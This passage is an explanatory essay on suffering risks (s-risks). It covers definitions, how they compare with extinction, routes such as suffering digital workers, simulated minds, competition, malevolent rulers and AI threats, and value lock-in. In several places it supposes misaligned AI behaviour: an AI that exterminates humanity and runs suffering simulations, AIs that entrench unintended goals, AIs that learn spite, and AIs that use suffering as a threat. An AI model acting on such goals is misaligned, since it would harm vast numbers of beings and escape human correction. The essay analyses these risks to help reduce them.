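# Suffering risks from the long-term trajectory of a surviving civilisation

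## What is a suffering risk, and how does it differ from extinction?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of an event that would cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale. The term is used in moral philosophy and in research on the long-term future, where the main concern has been human extinction. People who study suffering risks hold that extinction may not be the worst outcome. A civilisation that survives, spreads beyond Earth and creates vast numbers of new minds could also create unprecedented suffering, and on some moral views such a future would be worse than extinction.

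The more familiar worry, extinction, goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only total destruction ends a history that might run for another billion years. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, builds on this argument and explicitly assumes that people's lives usually have significant positive value and that this value adds up across lives. Research on suffering risks examines futures in which the first assumption is false for some or most minds.

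### Two definitions

The usual definition comes from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. It defines suffering risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. Expected future suffering is the amount of suffering in each possible future multiplied by that future's probability, added up across all possible futures. An event counts if the suffering it would cause is sizeable compared with that total. The total includes only suffering that people's actions can affect. The universe might hold a great deal of suffering that nobody from Earth can ever influence, and including it could make even an enormous preventable disaster look trivial.

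A simpler definition, from Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), requires severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Daniel's talk notes, *S-risks* (2017), give both definitions. The historical one is easier to picture because it compares future suffering with known suffering, such as that of farmed animals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, farms and slaughterhouses killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat in the 1970s and about 70 billion by 2020. The guide suggests that the rise of factory farming plausibly caused a large fraction of all suffering in history.

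The two definitions can classify the same event differently. Suppose our best forecast is that the future will contain a million times as much suffering as Earth has seen so far. An event that added a hundred times the historical total would qualify under the simpler definition, but it would raise the expected total by only one part in ten thousand. Under the relative definition the event is minor, as it would be for somebody deciding where to put effort. However, the relative definition is vague because nobody knows how much suffering to expect, so two people with different forecasts can disagree about which events qualify.

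Neither definition includes happiness, which often causes confusion, so Sotala and Gloor separate three outcomes. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, part of the population at some time suffers so severely that its suffering far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history, however well everyone else is doing. In a *net suffering outcome*, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber lives filled mostly with happiness at some time. In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, they outnumber them among everyone who will ever live. A suffering risk can therefore come true in a future that most people would still consider very good.

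### How the categories cross

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is one way to meet that definition, and Bostrom's 2013 paper lists three others. These are defined in relation to technological maturity, which is roughly the highest level of productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly reach. Humanity might remain below that level for ever. It might reach the level in a dismal and irreparable way, which Bostrom calls flawed realisation. Or it might reach the level with good prospects but come to ruin later.

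A suffering risk that is also an existential risk would most naturally be classed as a flawed realisation. But Bostrom's own examples of that class mostly describe missing value, such as a rich civilisation of machines without consciousness, or minds much less happy than they could have been. He uses "dismally" flawed to mean that only a small part of the possible value comes about, so the class includes both a nearly empty universe and a universe of torment. Sotala and Gloor want to distinguish the two, and point out that his chart of risks includes a "hellish" severity, one step beyond death, but that he places no concrete outcome there. Bostrom does allow that an existential catastrophe need not be bad overall, and writes that one could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen.

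The categories cross, as a table of examples shows.

| | Existential risk | Not an existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Suffering risk** | An AI with goals that nobody intended fills the universe with severe suffering | 10^25 unhappy beings come to exist in a future with 10^35 happy ones |
| **Not a suffering risk** | Humanity dies out and leaves nothing behind | A major worldwide recession, or a world war fought with conventional weapons |

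The AI example comes from *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an encyclopaedia entry for AI researchers by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish. The recession and the war come from Bostrom, who gives them as examples of global disasters from which humanity could recover.

The case in the upper right-hand cell is the one Althaus and Gloor use in their Center on Long-Term Risk essay. It involves 10^25 suffering beings (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support about that many minds, so the case amounts to one star's population suffering in a civilisation that fills ten billion stars. The amount of suffering is beyond anything in history, but it affects only one being in ten billion. If the civilisation does well by all the rest, its potential has hardly been drastically curtailed. Althaus and Gloor add that the future would have been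 better still had those 10^25 beings been happy too, so some potential is lost in a weak sense.

Even this verdict depends on a value judgement about the exchange rate, which is the number of units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. If the happy and unhappy lives are equally intense, the total stays positive for anyone whose exchange rate is below ten billion to one. For anyone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, the same future might count as ruined.

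Suffering risks are not quite a subclass of existential risks, though they are often classed that way. Grey and Segerie (2025) do so in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, as do ignoranceprior and colleagues. Daniel starts from the same classification but concedes an exception. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, some people would see humanity's potential as fulfilled, because they think the happiness outweighs the suffering. Part of the difficulty is that the concept of existential risk is itself unsettled. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear" what an existential catastrophe is, and one open choice is whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value.

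For a comparison with suffering risks, extinction has to mean that humanity dies out and leaves no successors. If an AI system killed every human and then settled other stars, the species would be gone, but something humans had made would still be building and using minds. The death of all humans would not guarantee that suffering stops. For example, ignoranceprior and colleagues imagine an AI that wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations.

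### Trajectories

Most suffering risks concern what happens over a very long time after some turning point. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) defines a trajectory as the path that civilisation takes over the whole future period in which it could exist. The paper treats anything that traces back to the present population as human civilisation, including societies led by machines. It distinguishes four types of trajectory.

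On a *status quo* trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is. Baum and colleagues doubt that this can last, because the warming Sun will make Earth uninhabitable within a few hundred million to a few billion years, and the present pace of technical and social change suggests an upheaval much sooner. *Catastrophe* trajectories include extinction, but also collapses that some people survive. The long-term outcome of a collapse depends on whether the survivors keep or regain farming and then industry. Baum and colleagues think industry would be harder to recover, since it arose independently only once and the cheapest fossil fuels are gone. A *technological transformation* trajectory begins with a breakthrough, perhaps in nanotechnology, biotechnology or AI, that fundamentally changes civilisation's course. On an *astronomical* trajectory, civilisation expands beyond its home planet. One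 future can belong to several types, since a breakthrough in AI might end in catastrophe or make it possible to reach other stars.

A civilisation's trajectory can be drawn as a curve over time, and the curve can fall below zero if it measures quality of life rather than population. Baum and colleagues count an experience as negative when, other things being equal, the person would rather be unconscious than have it. If such experiences predominate, growth makes matters worse, and the curve falls where it would otherwise rise. They regard this as possible on both transformation and astronomical trajectories.

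### Why space dominates the numbers

The astronomical type matters most for suffering risks because of its size. Bostrom calculates that if Earth alone supported a billion people at a time for a billion years, there would be about 10^16 lives of normal length. For biological humans across the accessible universe, he gives a lower bound of 10^34 years of life, or about 10^32 lives of a hundred years each. If most future minds run on computers, the lower bound rises to 10^54 subjective years, or 10^52 lives of normal length.

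With totals this large, even a tiny fraction is a huge number of lives. If one in a trillion of the lives in the biological figure were miserable, there would be 10^20 miserable lives, ten thousand times as many as all the lives in Bostrom's estimate for Earth.

Space also offers time and room to grow. Baum and colleagues note that stars should go on shining for about 10^14 years, far longer than Earth will stay habitable. Colonies that found further colonies could multiply exponentially at first. But once a civilisation has filled each region as full as it can and its frontier is moving outward at a constant top speed, it can grow only with the cube of time, because it occupies at most a sphere whose radius grows at that speed. Even so, Baum and colleagues expect the largest and most lasting civilisations to come from space colonisation.

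These figures describe what physics seems to permit and are not forecasts. The highest one matters for suffering only if digital minds (minds that run on computers) can feel, which the Center on Long-Term Risk guide acknowledges is controversial among philosophers. Bostrom uses the numbers to argue for preventing existential catastrophe, because he expects the lives to be worth living. But a larger civilisation could also contain more suffering, so people who fear that outcome can use the same arithmetic.

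### Suffering by action and by omission

The guide sorts suffering risks by mechanism. *Incidental* suffering is a by-product of some large project, and *agential* suffering is harm that somebody intends. Both result from action. *Natural* suffering, such as that of wild animals today, arises without any agent's intervention. It becomes a suffering risk by omission, when a civilisation could reduce it on a vast scale but does not make this a priority. If settlers carried wildlife to other planets, the animals there would suffer much as they do on Earth, but the guide classes this as incidental because somebody put them there.

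Extinction without successors would prevent all the suffering that a civilisation was going to cause. Other suffering would continue, and there would be no civilisation left that might one day relieve it. Somebody who cares only about suffering therefore cannot rank extinction against survival just by estimating the harm that survivors would cause. They would also have to subtract the harm that survivors would prevent, which is at least as hard to estimate.

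### Alignment, and the history of the idea

Powerful AI systems could strongly influence civilisation's trajectory. Alignment means making such systems pursue what their designers or humanity intend. According to the guide, solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent suffering risks from AI.

The idea is recent. Brian Tomasik, who wrote early essays on how a spacefaring future would affect the amount of suffering, published *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* in 2013. In their 2016 Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor credited him with essentially coining the term, gave the concept its usual definition and argued that the problem was neglected. In 2017 Sotala and Gloor wrote about it in an academic journal, and Daniel presented it at a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Tobias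 Baumann proposed the division into incidental, agential and natural risks in 2018 and published a book on the subject, *Avoiding the Worst*, in 2022. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists 140 outputs between 2009 and 2026, and the organisation now describes its goal as addressing worst-case risks from advanced AI.

Much of this literature comes from a small group. Gloor contributed to both definitions, and he, Sotala and Daniel all worked for the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, so agreement among their texts is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

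These definitions leave three questions open. How could a surviving civilisation come to cause suffering on this scale, and how likely is that? How does such a future compare with extinction under moral views that give special weight to suffering? And under those views, is alignment work better than other work against extinction, given that it might also make the worst outcomes more likely?

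## How could a surviving civilisation come to cause vast suffering?

A civilisation that could settle other stars could presumably also feed, heal and house everyone in it, which is why Bostrom expects future lives to be worth living. Sotala and Gloor agree that it would have the means to do so, but doubt that it would use them for everyone. They cite World Food Programme figures from 2017, when 795 million people went hungry while a third of all food produced was wasted. They add that advances in seafaring helped traders ship close to 12 million Africans into slavery.

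Any account of suffering risks has to explain who would cause the suffering and why nobody able to stop it would do so. Sotala and Gloor group their answers by the role of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Some outcomes arise because nobody has overall control, so no authority can stop rivals from pushing each other into ruthlessness or individuals from using new technology to be cruel. A superintelligence could prevent these outcomes if it became a *singleton*, a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Other outcomes arise because a superintelligence has control but the wrong goals. It might build workers that suffer, simulate minds that feel, or pursue a version of human values with a serious flaw (a near miss).

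In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, revised until 2019), Tomasik concentrates on futures in which humans stay in charge, and expects suffering to grow even then. His scenarios are the spread of wild animals, simulations of sentient beings, suffering inside useful computations, and "black swans" that nobody has yet imagined. He estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents, leaving happiness out of the count. The black swans alone add little support to that figure, since an unforeseen discovery could also reduce suffering. Tomasik replies that if people found a huge new source of computing power, most would use it to run more minds, some of which would suffer.

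### Minds that work

In the simplest case, a civilisation causes vast suffering through indifference rather than malice. A government, or an AI in control of many stars, creates minds to do a great deal of mining, building and calculating. The design that needs the fewest resources includes something like pain, and nobody in charge cares enough to use a different one. Grey and Segerie describe a version in which trillions of artificial minds work as digital slaves. Components of a larger program might also suffer, such as a process that learns from rewards and penalties. Tomasik calls these components suffering subroutines.

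Sotala and Gloor infer from animals that pain may be the simplest way of guiding behaviour, and that an AI building its own workers might therefore make them able to feel it. Pain steers an animal away from damage, and it is common enough that a committee of the US National Research Council advised treating at least all vertebrates as capable of it. The inference is weak, because natural selection works by small changes to existing bodies, whereas an engineer can start afresh. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that run on "gradients of bliss", for whom a setback would feel less wonderful but never bad. If such minds worked equally well, preventing pain would not reduce efficiency. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk guide, vast suffering is unlikely to arise this way by default if painless minds are very easy to design. If they are hard to design, some of those in power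 may not make the effort.

Such workers might also have few good experiences to offset the bad ones. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing in fear, while joy encourages open-ended play that builds skills and friendships. An AI creating obedient specialists would have a use for fear but little use for joy. But the hypothesis is about human emotions and may not apply to minds designed from scratch.

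Several kinds of ruler might tolerate such a workforce. An AI whose designers taught it to care only about humans could ignore every other mind, and an AI whose alignment had failed completely might attach no value to avoiding suffering. Even an AI that counted suffering as bad could create it to avoid delaying space colonisation. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay loses the equivalent of 10^14 potential lives. By that estimate, an hour spent looking for a painless way to build colonisation robots would lose 3.6 × 10^17 lives, so an AI whose only goal was to maximise happiness minus suffering might go ahead without looking for one.

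Tomasik applies similar reasoning to the "paperclip maximiser", a stock example of an AI that pursues a pointless goal, turning everything within reach into paperclips. He thinks that an AI clever enough to take over the world would also do science, experiment on sentient creatures and build robots to run its mines and factories, and that some of these creatures and robots might suffer.

The nearest precedents are slavery and factory farming. Slaveholders mostly wanted cheap labour, and farmers want cheap meat and eggs. In both cases the suffering is mainly a by-product, and the victims have no say in it. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations that 68 billion land animals were slaughtered for food in 2012, more than nine for every person then alive. This is in line with the guide's count.

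Factory farming is good evidence that people will tolerate immense suffering in beings who are out of sight and unable to bargain. It is weaker evidence that future producers will find suffering useful, because farmers have to use animals that can already suffer, while designers of digital workers may be able to choose what those workers feel. More efficient technology can also end a cruel practice. Sotala and Gloor report Ben West's argument that people are "not evil, just lazy", and would give up factory farming if meat grown from cells became cheaper, much as machines reduced the demand for slaves. West admits that the same laziness could lead to suffering elsewhere, for instance in game worlds full of characters that can feel.

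### Simulated minds

An AI might also create suffering while trying to find something out. If it models a person in enough detail, the model may itself be able to suffer. Bostrom coined the word *mindcrime* for harm that takes place inside an AI's own thought processes, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering, another organisation that works on these risks.

A civilisation would have many reasons to run such models. An AI might want to predict how people will behave in a conflict. It might replay the evolution of life many times to learn how often intelligence arises, and so whether to expect other intelligent life nearby. Tomasik adds that it might use simulations to plan for war. Game-playing programs already choose moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations and compares the results. A military AI that did the same with lifelike simulated soldiers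 would create and discard a new population for every battle it considered. Tomasik expects better methods to replace this one, but doubts that planners will ever stop using simulations of some kind. He also expects people to simulate nature for its beauty and to keep simulated pets.

Simulated suffering may be harder to remove than the suffering of workers. A factory owner loses nothing by switching to a painless production method that costs the same, but a scientist who removes hunger and predators from a simulated ecosystem changes what is being studied. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide gives this as one reason why even people with no wish to cause harm might leave the suffering in. The other is that intervening takes time and effort.

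A useful simulation may not need much detail. A weather forecaster does not model every molecule of air, and an AI predicting whether an enemy will surrender may need little more than statistics. Today's simulations are far too coarse to create suffering. The danger arises only if fine-grained models provide information that coarser ones cannot, and if that information is worth the extra computing power. This may be true of only a minority of questions about minds.

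For hundreds of millions of years, animals have starved, fallen ill and eaten one another without anyone intending it, and an accurate simulation of evolution would repeat all of this. The history of research is more relevant to whether anyone would create such a simulation. The guide mentions animal testing and past experiments on people who had not consented, which show that researchers have been willing to cause harm for the sake of knowledge. But researchers have also come to accept strict rules for experiments on humans, so the practice can change once people recognise that the subjects matter.

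### Wild animals on other worlds

A surviving civilisation could cause vast suffering by spreading wildlife beyond Earth, even if it never created a new kind of mind. As the Center for Reducing Suffering points out, wild animals make up the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth and face hunger, injury, disease and predation. Many species produce huge numbers of young, most of which die soon after birth. The total amount of suffering in nature is uncertain because it is unclear how much a fish suffers if it dies within hours of hatching.

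Settlers might carry this life with them by terraforming planets, altering them until organisms from Earth can live there. Someone might also attempt directed panspermia, sending microbes to distant planets and leaving them to evolve. Tomasik notes that some people regard spreading life as a moral duty. People who value untouched nature for its own sake also probably wouldn't accept a digital imitation.

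Terraforming is less likely to cause vast suffering because it would be slow. Tomasik cites estimates that it would take at least thousands of years, and he expects human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred. Machines do not need breathable air, so there might be little demand for a second Earth by the time anyone could finish one. He thinks panspermia is the larger problem in the long run because small capsules of microbes would be relatively easy to send. However, life on Earth consisted of microbes for about three billion years before animals appeared, so many planets that received a capsule might never hold anything able to suffer.

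A spacefaring civilisation could also help wild animals on other planets, if there are any. Pearce calls such efforts "cosmic rescue missions". The Center on Long-Term Risk guide lists reasons they might never happen: people may not care about alien animals, may care more about other projects or about leaving nature alone, or may fear making things worse. The same reasons help explain why people do so little for wild animals on Earth, although better forecasting would weaken the fear of doing harm.

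Tomasik argues that colonisation would probably increase suffering even if the rescue missions went ahead. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and living things use a small share of that. A civilisation that captured most of a star's output could run far more minds than any natural ecosystem supports, and total suffering would rise unless suffering were extremely rare among those minds. But if the civilisation used nearly all of that energy for non-sentient computation, total suffering might not rise.

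### Competition

Competition could cause vast suffering even if nobody is cruel and most people would prefer a kind world. If many rivals share control of the future, one that gives up some of its members' welfare for speed or strength gains an advantage, and the others must follow or lose ground. After enough rounds, the survivors are those that gave up the most, even if all of them regret it. Sotala and Gloor use an example from the essayist Scott Alexander. If every country halved its armed forces and spent the savings on infrastructure, nearly everyone would be better off, yet no country has an incentive to do so on its own.

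Bostrom imagines an economy in which digital copies of human brains do almost all the work. Copying is cheap, so employers would make more and more copies of whichever workers produced most, and these might be happy or anxious. In his illustration, a runner on a steep treadmill will get no break until death, 49 years away. The economist Robin Hanson has studied a similar economy at length and expects its workers to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor object that his prediction holds only as long as productivity and well-being happen to go together. The same objection applies to pessimistic predictions, since nobody has shown that misery is more productive.

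They try to resolve the question with more general evidence. A good life needs many things to go right and can fail if one goes wrong, so changes that take no account of welfare are more likely to harm it than to improve it. Bad events also tend to affect people for longer than good ones. On average, people never fully recover their former well-being after disability, widowhood or divorce, whereas the lift from a marriage or a new job almost disappears with time. As counter-evidence, they cite a study of slum-dwellers in Calcutta who were more satisfied with their lives than an outsider might expect, but it mainly measured life satisfaction, which can be high in someone who often feels bad. All of this evidence comes from humans, and competition between digital workers could change those workers' psychology.

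Natural selection is the clearest example of competition that takes no account of welfare. Animals have the feelings that helped their ancestors survive and breed, however unpleasant those feelings are. Digital workers could undergo similar selection, because they would vary, multiply by copying and disappear when they became unprofitable. But people, unlike animals, can foresee where a race is heading and agree to stop it. An agreement would need enforcement, which a singleton could provide. Tomasik mentions Caspar Oesterheld's worry that competition might return even then, because a singleton that feared rivals from other planets might rush to build more powerful successors before it could check that they shared its goals.

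### Cruelty and hatred

A small minority of people want others to suffer, and one of them might come to rule. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, study people who score very highly on at least some of the "Dark Tetrad" traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Such people often seek power, and some of these traits may help them get it. Hitler ordered a film of the executions of men who had plotted to kill him in 1944 and, by Albert Speer's account, had it shown repeatedly. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture.

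Past dictators grew old, depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and faced rivals abroad. Althaus and Baumann ask what would happen if someone like Hitler or Stalin had an obedient AI and could escape death by copying his mind onto a computer. He might gain control of the Earth and eventually of much more, with nobody left to restrain him. If digital minds can feel, he could also create as many victims as his computers could run.

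The historical evidence for the influence of malevolent leaders is suggestive but limited. Hitler, Stalin and Mao presided over several of the worst atrocities on record, but Althaus and Baumann concede that political instability and extreme ideologies might explain more than personality does. Historians may also notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm. In support of their view, Althaus and Baumann point out that some people who rose within autocratic systems, such as Atatürk and Gorbachev, governed fairly well, which suggests that character matters when one person holds most of the power. They describe the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broader dangers, such as wars between great powers, as fairly weak. *What is malevolence?*, a later overview of these traits, identifies almost no published studies that examine them from a long-term perspective.

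Hatred on principle may be more dangerous than sadism because many more people can share it. Althaus points out in *David Althaus's Shortform* that fanatics may believe it is morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers. They may also count almost everyone outside their movement as a wrongdoer. A comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want power but have no reason to make anyone suffer for ever and would be open to compromise.

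Genocide is the obvious precedent for organised hatred. It shows that a modern state can turn its administration, railways and industry against a group of people. But its perpetrators want their victims gone, whereas suffering on a cosmic scale would require somebody to keep victims alive or create new ones. Althaus also names concentration camps, the Gulag and hell. The idea of hell is the closest match to this future because the wrongdoer never dies, and its long history suggests that many people can accept endless punishment as just.

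Historians and sociologists also disagree about what drove the killing. In another discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a doctoral student in sociology appeals to the Frankfurt School, German social theorists responding to fascism and war. They thought the danger lay in reasoning only about efficiency and control, without regard for ethics. The student mentions the Indonesian massacres of 1965 and 1966, which killed between 500,000 and a million people with encouragement from Western governments that claimed to stand for freedom. A co-author replies that the Nazis rejected reason and merely used its tools, and that fanatical anti-communism drove the massacres in Indonesia. If the student is right, keeping fanatics out of power would not be enough to prevent future atrocities, because people in respectable institutions can also do terrible things while regarding themselves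 as rational.

Cruelty could occur on a vast scale without a ruler directing it. Sotala and Gloor consider a superintelligence that gives every living person a planet or a galaxy and makes no rules about what happens there. If one person in a million used theirs to torture others, a population of eight billion would produce 8,000 such places. Entertainment could also cause suffering. Romans watched gladiators die, and a player of a modern computer game may kill thousands of characters. Today's characters feel nothing, but if later ones did, a popular game might contain far more victims than players.

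AI systems could acquire cruel motives too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide suggests that training might favour a willingness to harm others, for the same reasons that evolution produced spite in humans, or that a system might pick up vengefulness from human writing. The Center now has a research agenda on spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness in large language models, which are AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text. So far, no such trait is known to have put anyone at risk on a large scale.

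### Threats and war

Suffering can also be a bargaining tool. One power might threaten to create great numbers of miserable minds unless a rival that cares about suffering makes a concession. If the rival refuses, the first power may carry out the threat to make its next one believable. This can happen even if neither side enjoys the result or thinks it good. The threat works only because its target cares about suffering, so that concern makes a civilisation easier to blackmail. Sotala and Gloor therefore warn against making the reduction of suffering an AI's emergency goal in a world where it has rivals.

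Armies besieging cities have long inflicted suffering as a calculated way to influence a third party. They cut off food, promise mercy to those who surrender and sometimes punish those who refuse as a warning to others. A power with enough computers could create digital minds to use as hostages, while a besieging army can threaten only the people already inside the walls.

Wars and threats that are carried out usually leave both sides worse off than a deal would have. Very capable AI systems might be better than humans at finding such deals. The Center on Long-Term Risk guide accepts that they would have an incentive to find them, but argues that the known causes of war between rational states would also apply to AI systems. For example, each side may exaggerate its strength or be unable to guarantee that it will keep its promises, and greater intelligence does not automatically solve either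 problem. Human temperament may make things worse. Althaus and Baumann write that people with malevolent traits appear readier than others to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining, and they worry that AI systems might inherit these tendencies.

People who work on suffering risks take this route seriously. In its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes its research as mainly about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems. This focus reflects a small organisation's judgement about where its effort is best spent, not an estimate of how likely such conflicts are.

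### Can digital minds suffer?

Digital workers, simulated people, game characters and manufactured hostages can suffer only if a mind that runs on a computer can feel. Those who think it can argue that feeling depends on how a system processes information, not on what the system is made of. On this view, a program that reproduced every relevant step by which a brain produces pain would be in pain. Critics object that a simulated storm makes nothing wet, so simulated pain need not hurt anyone. Defenders reply that a simulated calculation still gives a real answer. No experiment has settled whether pain is more like the storm or the calculation.

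People who accept the premise still disagree about how complex a program must be to suffer. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an AI indifferent to suffering could create enormous numbers of sufferers by accident, as Sotala and Gloor point out. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model (a system's internal picture of itself), as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, suffering subroutines would be rarer. A detailed copy of a human brain would still have such a self-model, so doubts about complexity weaken the case for suffering subroutines much more than the case for simulated people. The objection about the storm would defeat both cases if it succeeds.

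Evidence about whether an AI system can feel pain is hard to find. People infer from a dog's behaviour, nervous system and common ancestry with humans that it feels pain. An AI system has neither the nervous system nor the ancestry, and a language model has learned from human writing how a person in pain talks, so its words are poor evidence either way. Tomasik thinks it moderately likely that most intelligent civilisations are conscious, because consciousness seems useful for planning and for modelling oneself, but he adds that he may be unable to imagine intelligence without it.

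Grey and Segerie argued in September 2025 that if artificial minds are sentient, people who create them carelessly could make them suffer. They add that such scenarios may look like science fiction, but that some researchers think the stakes justify attention.

Someone who gives the premise a one in ten chance of being true should divide the expected suffering on the digital routes by ten. That correction is small, because Bostrom's lower bound for the digital population is 10^20 times his lower bound for the biological one. The digital routes can therefore dominate an expected-value calculation even for a sceptic. Some people will see this as a reason to study those routes, and others as a reason to distrust a calculation that depends so heavily on a question nobody knows how to answer.

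If digital minds cannot feel, only living creatures will be able to suffer, and they are slow to breed and difficult to move between stars. Settlers could still bring livestock and wildlife, a tyrant with advanced medicine could keep prisoners alive for a long time, and rival powers could starve each other's cities. If people on each of a thousand planets slaughtered as many animals as people on Earth did in 2012, they would kill 68 trillion a year. But machines would probably travel better than people or cattle. If unfeeling machines did most of the settling and had no reason to breed animals, a civilisation could spread across many galaxies and add very little suffering.

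## Would a bad course last, and can it be changed now?

Anyone who acts today to prevent far-future suffering assumes that a bad trajectory can last for a very long time and that present action can change it in predictable ways. If bad trajectories soon correct themselves, total suffering will stay far below what space colonisation makes possible. If they persist but nobody can tell which actions make them more likely, the stakes are enormous but nobody knows what to do about them.

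### Drift and lock-in

Empires, religions and moral codes have changed so often that many people expect the effects of almost any action, other than preventing extinction, to "wash out" in the long run. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, accepts that history has drifted but attributes this to causes that may soon disappear. Rulers die and cannot fix the values of the next generation, new inventions destabilise whoever holds power, droughts and epidemics weaken governments, and rivals conquer them. Without these causes, civilisation could settle into one lasting course, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before settling in one slot.

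Forethought takes its definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, an earlier paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any mental work a human can.) A feature of civilisation becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any serious probability afterwards. A locked-in feature may still change, as in a society that can never escape a cycle of boom and bust. There is no sharp line between lock-in and path dependence, the broader idea that outcomes depend on earlier events which could easily have gone differently.

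AI systems with stable goals are the best-known route to lock-in. A dominant government that wanted its constitution to last forever could train an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then put the system in charge of a robot army and police force. It would store copies of the system in many places, so that no single disaster could destroy them all. As the working copies learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same goal. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

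The scheme works only if the government can give an AI system a precise goal and verify that the system keeps it, which requires some success at alignment. But a misaligned AI could use the same methods to preserve a goal nobody intended.

Rulers could also design their subjects. If most future minds are artificial, their makers can choose what those minds want, and rulers will not need to monitor a population designed to love them. Even without a dictator, designing minds could stop values from changing. Moral progress may depend on young people growing up with views unlike their parents', and a society that designs its young to share its views would lose that source of change. If people today fixed their descendants' values, those descendants would presumably go on accepting factory farming.

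A single dominant power would remove competition between states, which is another cause of drift. Forethought expects rapid AI progress to favour such a power, because a small lead can become decisive when capabilities grow faster and faster. The power would not need permanent security at the start. A world government that is safe for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

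Rulers have tried to entrench their values. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a dissenting Christian sect, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. Yet within three centuries of the crusade, the Church had begun to lose much of northern Europe to the Reformation. The example is good evidence that powerful people want lock-in, but it also shows that they have been bad at achieving it without new technology.

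An early division of space could lock in values even if no single power dominates. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), also from Forethought, argues that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. Attackers would have to cross light-years and hit precise targets, while defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If so, the first owners could keep their stars indefinitely, whether they arrived first or won them at auction, and neighbours could not rescue a cruel owner's victims by force. Settlement might start soon after advanced AI arrives, since Forethought estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to galaxies beyond it.

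A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the 2025 paper, asked what would happen if several undying institutions had conflicting values. Natural selection might continue among them, leaving the future no more fixed than the evolution of life on Earth. Strong defences would slow this by protecting weaker institutions, but groups could still compete for unclaimed stars. Continued competition would offer little reassurance, since it is one of the ways a civilisation could come to cause suffering.

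Forethought expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread, to fall by about a third this century. It attributes most of the fall to events other than extinction or an AI takeover. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. These are one organisation's judgements, and they depend heavily on AGI arriving soon and speeding up technology. They also cover every kind of lock-in, including kinds that would prevent suffering, such as permanent legal protection for digital minds.

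### How long a bad state might last

A locked-in state could last a very long time without being permanent. *Until the stars burn out*, an essay on the stakes of lock-in, gives such a state an average probability k of ending in any year. Its expected duration is then (1/k) − 1 years, or 999,999 years if k is one in a million. The essay's guesses for k range from one in 100,000 to one in a trillion, which it treats as roughly a 50 per cent confidence interval. If the state also spreads in all directions at a steady speed, its volume grows with the cube of time, so doubling k would cut the expected total suffering about sixteenfold.

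A bad course could end through a catastrophe or a change of plan. An AI that used suffering workers as a means to something else would have a reason to replace them if it found a better means, even if its goals stayed the same. Stable goals therefore give much less reason to expect suffering to last when it is a by-product of indifference than when a cruel ruler wants it, for example as endless punishment. But an indifferent ruler might never look for a better means.

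### Background risk

Even a perfectly stable regime cannot outlast its civilisation. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that people who describe an astronomically large future overlook how many chances it will have to end early.

Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century. Civilisation survives one century with probability 1 − r, two centuries with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on. The expected number of further centuries survived is the sum of these probabilities:

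(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + … = (1 − r)/r

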